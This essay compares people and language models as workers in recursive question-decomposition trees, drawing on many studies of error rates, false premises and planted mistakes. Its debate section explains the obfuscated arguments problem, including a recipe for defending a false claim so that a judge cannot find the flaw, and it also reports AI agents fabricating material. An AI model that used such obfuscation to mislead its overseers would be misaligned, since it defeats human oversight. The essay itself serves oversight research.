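Two workers with the same error rate can produce very different trees. Suppose an argument has four steps and the tree uses the weakest-link rule. Worker A is generous and accepts 40% of flawed steps, but rejects only 5% of sound ones. Worker B is strict and accepts only 5% of flawed steps, but rejects 40% of sound ones. If flawed and sound steps are equally common, each worker is wrong on 22.5% of steps.

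| Root claim | A accepts it | B accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| True, with four sound steps | 81% | 13% |
| False, with one flawed step | 34% | 1% |

A tree of A workers accepts a third of these false claims, while a tree of B workers accepts almost none. But the tree of B workers also rejects most true claims, so it is of little use unless accepting a false claim would do serious harm.

Measuring accuracy on individual steps can favour the more dangerous worker. If half of the root claims are false and each false one has a single flawed step, only one step in eight is flawed. A would then be wrong on about 9% of steps and B on about 36%. A designer selecting for step accuracy would choose A, despite its 34% chance of accepting a false claim.

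A majority vote doesn't fix this. With three independent A workers at each step, the tree accepts 97% of true claims but still 34% of false ones. The vote removes a few wrong acceptances of the flawed step, but it also removes mistaken rejections of the sound steps, which had led the tree to reject some false claims by luck. If all three workers must accept each step, the tree accepts 54% of true claims and 4% of false ones. So the designer can correct for a known bias by changing the rule, as long as the workers' errors are mostly independent.

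Both people and models can fall in either column. The crowd workers who mildly agreed with every statement in the 2022 survey were an extreme version of A. Gemini 3 Flash leaned towards B when it was instructed to check premises. At its rates on the Wikidata questions, a four-step tree would accept 34% of true claims and 3% of false ones. A different instruction might well have moved it the other way, so a designer has to measure which way a model leans with the prompt she intends to use.

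### Errors that nobody notices

A parent can ask again when a child gives a garbled answer, but it has no reason to doubt a fluent wrong one. Suppose one child is wrong 10% of the time, and four-fifths of its wrong answers are obviously garbled. Another is wrong only 5% of the time, but always fluently. If the parent repeats the question until the answer isn't garbled, the first child's final answers are wrong only 2.2% of the time. In a tree of 13 nodes, the root answer is right 75% of the time with the first kind of child and 51% with the second. The repeats add about 9% to the number of calls.

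This assumes that the second attempt starts fresh and that the parent doesn't try to interpret the garbled reply. In Meyerson and colleagues' Towers of Hanoi experiment, discarding badly formatted answers led to fewer shared errors than repairing them did.

Santos tested visible and invisible failures directly. Software passed each worker's result to the next worker and checked its format, required fields and whether it cited a suitable rule. In the visible failure, a worker did not reply in time. In the invisible failure, Santos replaced one worker's result with a wrong one that looked correct and cited a plausible but wrong rule. The table shows how often the final tax decision was right.

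| Arrangement | Normal | One worker times out | One plausible wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single model without the software | 75.5% | 73.5% | 56.0% |
| One worker | 72.0% | 88.0% | 40.5% |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 81.0% | 34.5% |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 83.5% | 34.5% |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 77.5% | 31.0% |

The timeouts did little harm, because the software detected them and retried the request. With one worker they even raised accuracy. Santos suggests that restarting the whole case produced extra drafts for the checks to select from, at almost three times the usual cost.

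The plausible wrong result passed the checks and lowered accuracy in every arrangement, with the largest drop where several workers divided the steps. Later workers treated a checked result as fact. The arrangements that used the software replaced the planted result in about 78% of cases, but some replacements were also wrong, and some workers had already relied on the planted one.

The gap between the first row and the others is probably too large, because the experiment changed the single model's result only after the model had finished its other steps. Santos also used only 40 cases and one model family, and calls the study a pilot. But the wrong result spread the same way the invented placebo did.

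### A flaw that no single node can locate

Someone who inspects the steps can still miss invisible errors. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on tests of debate, in which two AI systems, or people standing in for them, argue for opposing answers before a human judge. The debaters split a large argument into smaller claims, and the judge follows one branch down to a claim she can check. This works if the honest debater can lead her to the flaw in the other side's argument. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither debater can find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

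Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. A standard test shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime and offers two subclaims: that it has no prime factor below some number X, and that it has none above X. At least one subclaim must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could find the factors. The honest debater can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can make the same reply to the proof that the test works.

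They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way, so that one claim in four is false, then one in eight. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 claims at the leaves is false. An inspector who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

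A worker who knows that one of 1,000 leaves is false, but not which one, should give each leaf a 99.9% chance of being true. Every leaf then passes the weakest-link rule, so the false conclusion is accepted. Multiplying the leaf probabilities gives about 37%, which is low enough to reject the conclusion. But an honest argument of the same length would also get 37% if the workers had the same slight doubt about each step. Barnes and Christiano found that, in honest arguments about physics problems, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

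Decomposition trees can have this problem even when no debate is involved. In a comment below the post, Barnes says the equivalent in a tree is a split that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Without unpacking the whole tree, an inspector can't always tell a bad split that led to a wrong answer from a good split that led to a right one.

One remedy is to write out the entire argument in steps that people can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains that an honest debater can then always win efficiently. But writing out the whole argument gives up much of the benefit of looking at only one branch. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that the version people can judge may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short.

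Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different remedy that doesn't require anyone to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. A second AI, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether the estimate is too high, too low or correct, and the debate continues from there. If the prover has hidden a flaw without knowing where it is, it can only guess which estimate is wrong. A similarly powerful estimator can therefore win by being reasonably doubtful of the subclaims.

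The drawback is that an honest prover also needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the subclaims' probabilities. The table compares two arguments, each with five independent subclaims.

| Chance that each subclaim is true | Conclusion needs any three | Conclusion needs all five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 59% |
| 85% | 97% | 44% |

The first argument is much more stable. If the prover has only arguments like the second, the method may reject a true conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, since a dishonest prover still can't expect to win. In their July 2026 revision, they correct an error in the main theorem and claim only to mitigate the problem.

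In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the work, Barnes praises the mathematics but doubts that it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments threaten recursive decomposition. She points out that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. A tree under the weakest-link rule is an argument of this kind. She also thinks such arguments may be hard to construct in practice, or that honest debaters in her experiments might have been able to make more use of independent evidence.

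Finding independent evidence is difficult. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell that they are independent. Irving acknowledges that systematic human bias could make the judgments unsafe before any debate begins.

Experiments haven't settled the matter. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with one to eight billion parameters to act as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions. Neither role clearly improved. In a sample debate, the subclaims were mostly unrelated and the estimates stayed near 50%. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives and the training method. Their result is weak evidence about whether this kind of debate would prevent obfuscation, because the models were small, the trees were shallow, and they didn't measure obfuscation.

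### Which differences reach the root

The table ranks the differences between people and models by how much they seem likely to affect the root. The ranking is a judgement, because the evidence comes from separate studies of different tasks. "Multiplied confidences" means that software multiplies the workers' stated probabilities and accepts the root claim if the result is high enough.

| Difference | Weakest-link rule | Multiplied confidences | Parent merges subanswers |
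|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | Can flip the root if workers pass a step that makes no sense | Can flip the root, since an invented fact may come with high confidence | Can flip the root |
| Wording | Leading questions let flawed steps through | Leading questions raise the result | A misread question can flip the root |
| Use of subanswers | No effect if parents don't see them | No effect if parents don't see them | Can flip the root |
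| Confidence | Matters only near the threshold | Can flip the root | Changes which answers the parent rechecks |
| Carry-over | A drifting standard can flip a borderline step | Small, unless many nodes drift together | Can flip the root if siblings use a word differently |
| Depth | Mostly cost | Mostly cost | Mostly cost, unless the question won't split |

False premises come first because they can pass every rule and still lead to fluent answers. Both people and models can miss them. Many people missed the wrong name in the question about Moses, and some older reasoning models answered bad questions more often than the ordinary models they were built from.

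The serious danger with wording is that a worker misunderstands what the parent wants. In Kłeczek and colleagues' analysis, misread requirements accounted for 51.5% of lost points, while incorrect results from the individual model calls that labelled or searched text and images accounted for only 2.5%. Those workers were all models, so the figures don't show whether people would misread less. Sensitivity to typos and layout matters less where a designer can clean up the text or pay for a second call with different wording.

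A parent that sees its children's answers can undo their work. If three children are each independently right 95% of the time, at least one is wrong 14% of the time. A model that defers too readily may pass that mistake on, while a person who clings to her first view may ignore a child that correctly contradicts it. These errors occur at few nodes, but every branch's answer passes through those nodes to reach the root.

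Overconfidence causes errors when software uses workers' stated confidence. On the questions built from Wikidata, GPT-4o was right 68% of the time and stated 94% confidence on average, while people were right 66% of the time and stated 70%. Suppose a root needs four such answers to be right, and their errors are independent. Multiplying GPT-4o's stated figures gives 78%, but the true chance is 21%. For people, the product is 24% and the true chance is 19%. With a threshold of 50%, the software would accept the model's conclusion and reject the people's, although the two are about equally reliable. Under a weakest-link rule with the same threshold, it would accept both, because 94% and 70% are each above 50%.

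Even a slight decline in accuracy with fatigue could matter in a tree that needs every node to be right. The image describers' accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6%, which would lower the chance of a right root in a 13-node tree from 76% to 64%. With models, fresh calls avoid most carry-over but require longer prompts.

Depth comes last because people and current models can both reason deeply enough for most small nodes. More reasoning can even hurt. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that extra steps compound a mistake when the model has split the problem badly or the individual steps are unreliable. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, small models without reasoning training made about as few errors per move as some reasoning models. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that the more expensive reasoning models would have cost more than GPT-4.1 mini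 even if they had made no mistakes, because the program would still have had to call them more than a million times.

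## Experiments that put both kinds of worker in the same pipeline

Separate studies of people and models can suggest which differences between them affect the root answer, but they can't settle it. A direct test would run the same tree with people and with models, change nothing else, and compare the root answers. Nobody seems to have published such a test, though several experiments come close.

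### Rebuilding crowd work with a model

*LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing both kinds of worker in the same pipeline. Students rebuilt several crowdsourcing pipelines, including Soylent's Find-Fix-Verify, with a language model in place of the paid workers. Each student ran a finished pipeline on three test cases and graded the results.

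The model could do some of the crowd's jobs. Its success varied and depended partly on how well the student understood what the model could do, so some of the failures may have been the student's fault.

People and models also responded differently to instructions. Models followed comparative requests, such as making a list "more diverse", but needed to be told which of several aims mattered most. People balanced competing aims without being told how, but stayed close to any examples they saw. Suppose a parent wants a short but complete list of a drug's side effects, and gives nausea as an example. A person would probably leave out trivial complaints, but might list mainly stomach problems. A model might list a wider range of effects, but need the parent to say whether brevity or completeness matters more.

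These observations are more useful as advice on writing subquestions than as measurements of the workers. The model is now obsolete, three cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and students who grade their own pipelines may be generous. The project also recruited no new crowd workers to compare with the model.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues had a different experience with comparative requests when they rebuilt three crowd workflows with GPT-3.5, including one for writing stories (*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, 2023). When they showed the model its earlier suggestions and told it to avoid them, its new suggestions seemed to follow the old ones more closely. They suspected that the prompt was too long and that it asked for two things at once. Using a separate call to spot repeats worked better. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that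 a model won't always avoid an example just because the prompt tells it to.

They could also compare the model with a real crowd, because Soylent's developers gave them the crowd's shortened versions of five texts. The table shows the edits the model and the crowd made to those texts.

| Worker | Edits to phrases | Edits to whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Soylent's crowd | 42 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 36 |

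The totals are similar, but three-quarters of the model's edits affected whole sentences, compared with 22% of the crowd's. In a tree, a worker who cuts whole sentences may be more likely to remove something the parent needs, such as a remark that half the patients dropped out.

But the pipelines also differed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had adapted theirs to the model by splitting its work into separate calls for editing, merging and deleting, and a call asked only to delete may well delete more. They also added software to check that each replacement was shorter and left quotations unchanged. The original crowd workers had understood both requirements without a rule.

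The other workflows needed changes too. In one that sorted items into categories, the original workers had received eight items at a time. GPT-3.5 tried to cover several items with one category, so the researchers gave it one item per call. In the story workflow, people had read the whole story so far, but the model's checks got worse when it was given the story unnecessarily.

A researcher who swaps workers therefore can't make a perfect comparison. Leaving the tasks unchanged may handicap the worker they weren't written for, and adapting them changes the tree as well as the worker.

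### A tree of book summaries

OpenAI had built a much larger tree two years earlier. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels. Software cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and usually reached a summary of the whole book after three rounds of merging.

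During training, people worked at the same nodes, writing example summaries or choosing the better of two that the model had written. Above the leaves, they usually worked from model-written summaries, because an all-human tree would have taken too long. A person needed about 6.5 minutes to read and summarise one passage, so 200 leaves would take nearly 22 hours. By comparison, one person took a little over 13 hours to read and summarise a whole book.

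For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote a summary, and rated the model's summaries on a seven-point scale. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Raters sometimes gave human summaries the same scores, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse.

Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than summaries from the individual nodes, partly because the two were scored differently. Raters judged a summary in the middle of the tree only against the text its writer had received, so a parent that repeated a child's mistake lost no marks. Raters of the whole-book summaries had read the book and could see any mistakes that remained.

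The test doesn't show whether people were better node workers than GPT-3, because the human writers had read the whole book and the model at the root had seen only summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but the model saw only that passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A person given the same passage might have made the same mistake.

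People and the model didn't always have the same context at the leaves either. To save time, people typically summarised a book's opening passages one after another, so they remembered text that the model had not received. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues doubted that this affected their conclusions but listed it among their mistakes.

### Is the worker or the question at fault?

A fairer comparison gives people and a model the same small tasks. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used 3,177 sentence segments from the abstracts of 200 scientific papers. Workers labelled each segment as background, purpose, method, finding or something else. The papers dated from 2022 or later, so that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen them in training.

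The 415 crowd workers had passed a qualifying task, and the researchers removed poor performers between batches. Workers gave each segment 20 labels on each of two screen designs, and the researchers tried eight methods of combining them. The best crowd result was 81.5% accurate, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4. Adding GPT-4's labels to the crowd's raised accuracy to 87.5%, which removed nearly a quarter of GPT-4's errors.

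The combination helped because the crowd was better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at everything else. This is fairly direct evidence that people and models can make different mistakes on the same questions. But only two of the eight methods beat GPT-4 alone, and a designer wouldn't know in advance which two.

Ambiguous questions sometimes cause both people and models to make mistakes. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate errors caused by a task's ambiguity from errors caused by the model. They used four tasks from education, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 labelled 150 items per task. Two graduate students labelled 40 of these with the same instructions and no time limit.

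Xu and colleagues report that GPT-5 was more accurate mainly because it made fewer model-caused errors. Task-caused errors differed by less than 1% between the two models on every task. If that is right, better models will do little to reduce errors caused by ambiguous subquestions.

But the result owes a lot to the formula. If people are wrong on a share h of items and the model is wrong on a share m, then

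task-caused errors = m × h / (h + m)

and the rest of the model's errors count as model-caused. The researchers apply this separately to near misses and to answers at least two levels away on the scale. The table shows what the formula gives for one of these kinds of error if people make it on 20% of items.

| Model's error rate | Task-caused | Model-caused |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
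| 30% | 12.0% | 18.0% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The model's error rate falls by 20 points, and the formula attributes 16.7 of them to model-caused errors. As long as the model is wrong at least as often as people are, the formula will attribute at least three-quarters of any improvement to model-caused errors. It also doesn't account for which items each worker got wrong, so it would give the same split if the people and the model had failed on completely different items.

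The distinction is still useful. The two students ranked the tasks by how clear the categories were, and their rankings matched the kinds of error they had made. But a designer would do better to compare answers question by question, as Suau and colleagues did with their word problems. If most people and most models get the same subquestion wrong, the parent should probably rewrite it, although the workers might instead share a misconception. If only the models get it wrong, a person may be the better worker for that node.

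### Recent swaps

The recent studies closest to a worker swap either change only the models or let people and models work in different ways. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) assigned different models to each role in a pipeline and traced where errors began. As planner, GPT-4o introduced an error in 11% of cases on a coding test, 29% on a logic test and 40% on AgiEval, a set of exam questions. Gemini was the most reliable planner, followed by Claude. The models' ranking was more consistent than their error rates, so a designer would have to measure the error rates again for each kind of question.

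Santos kept the same five tax steps and varied how many model workers shared them. The same approach would work for replacing models with people, but his study had no human workers.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared 48 people with four AI agent systems on 16 work tasks. The agents were 88–97% faster than an average person and cost 90–96% less, but they produced worse work, partly because they fabricated material and misused tools. They also did almost everything by writing programs. People and agents could each choose how to do the whole task, so the results don't show how they would compare at a single node.

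### When crowd workers use models

A new experiment with people would also have to make sure that the answers came from them. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* asked 161 people on Prolific, a marketplace for research participants, to summarise scientific abstracts, which is laborious for a person but easy for a chatbot. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish human summaries written before chatbots were common from summaries by ChatGPT and GPT-4. When they applied it to the new summaries, three ways of counting put the machine-written share between 33% and 35%.

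The researchers also recorded who pasted text, but didn't give the classifier this information. The classifier flagged 55% of summaries from people who had pasted something and only 9% of the rest, which makes the estimate more believable. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had found slightly higher rates on Amazon's marketplace a few weeks earlier.

Both estimates date from 2023, and comparable newer figures are hard to find. The share may well be higher now that chatbots can read images and some tools work without copying and pasting. It probably also depends on the task, since a chatbot saves a worker much less time on a one-word answer than on a summary.

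Asking people not to use chatbots helps only partly. In a second experiment with 720 people, the estimated rate of chatbot use was 27.6% without restrictions and 15.9% when the researchers directly asked people not to use chatbots and showed the abstract as an image that couldn't be copied. A vaguer request to use "your own words" had no significant effect. The researchers identified 31 people as chatbot users from other strong signs, such as implausibly fast work, but only 11 of them admitted it.

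Hidden chatbot use makes people look more like models than they are. If a third of the human workers passed on answers from the model they were being compared with, a true accuracy gap of 15 points would shrink to 10. Voting may suffer more, because in a group of three workers drawn from this pool, at least two would be passing on the model's answers 26% of the time. The model's mistakes could then win the vote. In the Prolific study, machine-written summaries were much more alike than human ones, scoring 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1%.

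He et al. collected their crowd labels in August and September 2023, so some of their workers may have used chatbots too. If so, the crowd's unaided accuracy is uncertain, and unaided workers' errors may differ from GPT-4's more than the results suggest.

Discarding suspicious answers afterwards could introduce a different bias. The summaries that the Prolific classifier flagged kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for the others, so a filter would remove some of the better work along with the cheating. Having people work under supervision, on computers without internet access, would be safer.

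### A test that isolates the worker

Suppose a researcher builds a set of trees like the migraine tree, each with a root, three children and nine leaves. Every worker at a given node gets the same question, text and reply form, including an option to call the question ill-posed. The texts are newer than the model's training data. The researcher then fills the roles in every combination:

| Leaves | Parents and root | What the combination tests |
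|---|---|---|
| People | People | Baseline |
| Models | People | The effect of replacing people at the leaves |
| People | Models | The effect of replacing people as mergers |
| Models | Models | Whether the two effects simply add up |

The combinations are needed because a worker's value may depend on the other workers in the tree. For example, a model parent might accept a wrong subanswer that a human parent would question, but that matters less if the leaf workers rarely make mistakes.

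Splitting needs a separate test because a new splitter produces a new tree. People and models could each split the same root questions, and the same mix of workers could answer both sets of subquestions. People should split some of the trees in the table and models should split others, in case either kind of worker does better with questions written by its own kind.

Time is harder to match than text, because a model can read and write far more in ten minutes than a person can. The researcher could give people ten minutes, try several token limits for the model, and check whether the limit changes the result. Each person should work on only one node per tree, and each model call should start fresh, so that neither has information about the tree from outside its node. The researcher should also put equal effort into testing each kind of worker's instructions on other trees first. Otherwise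 the experiment may measure the designer's skill, as the students' replications partly did.

Each tree then needs two versions. In the clean version, parents receive the subanswers exactly as the children wrote them. In the other, the researcher replaces one correct subanswer with a plausible mistake, such as "All patients in the comparison group took a placebo". Santos planted mistakes like this among models, but here human parents would receive them too. To test the leaves, the researcher could plant a false premise in a subquestion. Different people have to handle the two versions, because someone who saw both might remember the first.

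The main result is how much more often the root answer is wrong when a mistake is planted. If it is wrong in 20% of clean trees and 50% of trees with a planted mistake, the mistake raises the error rate by 30 percentage points. Without the clean trees for comparison, a worker who is often wrong would look easy to mislead. The researcher should also count how often parents reject correct subanswers, because a parent who distrusted everything would resist every planted mistake and still be a poor worker.

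The experiment would take a lot of human work. If one kind of worker gives a wrong answer at the root 30% of the time and the other 15%, the researcher needs about 120 trees for each combination to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Ought analysed 49 trees in its film-review experiment. At ten minutes per node, one version of the all-human combination would take 260 hours.

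Reusing answers would reduce the cost, since the same human leaf answers can go to both human and model parents. When a new model comes out, the researcher could also keep the all-human results and recruit people only to merge the new model's leaf answers. She would have to keep the trees and human answers private in the meantime so that the new model couldn't train on them. For the same reason, He and colleagues planned to keep their labels offline for at least a year.
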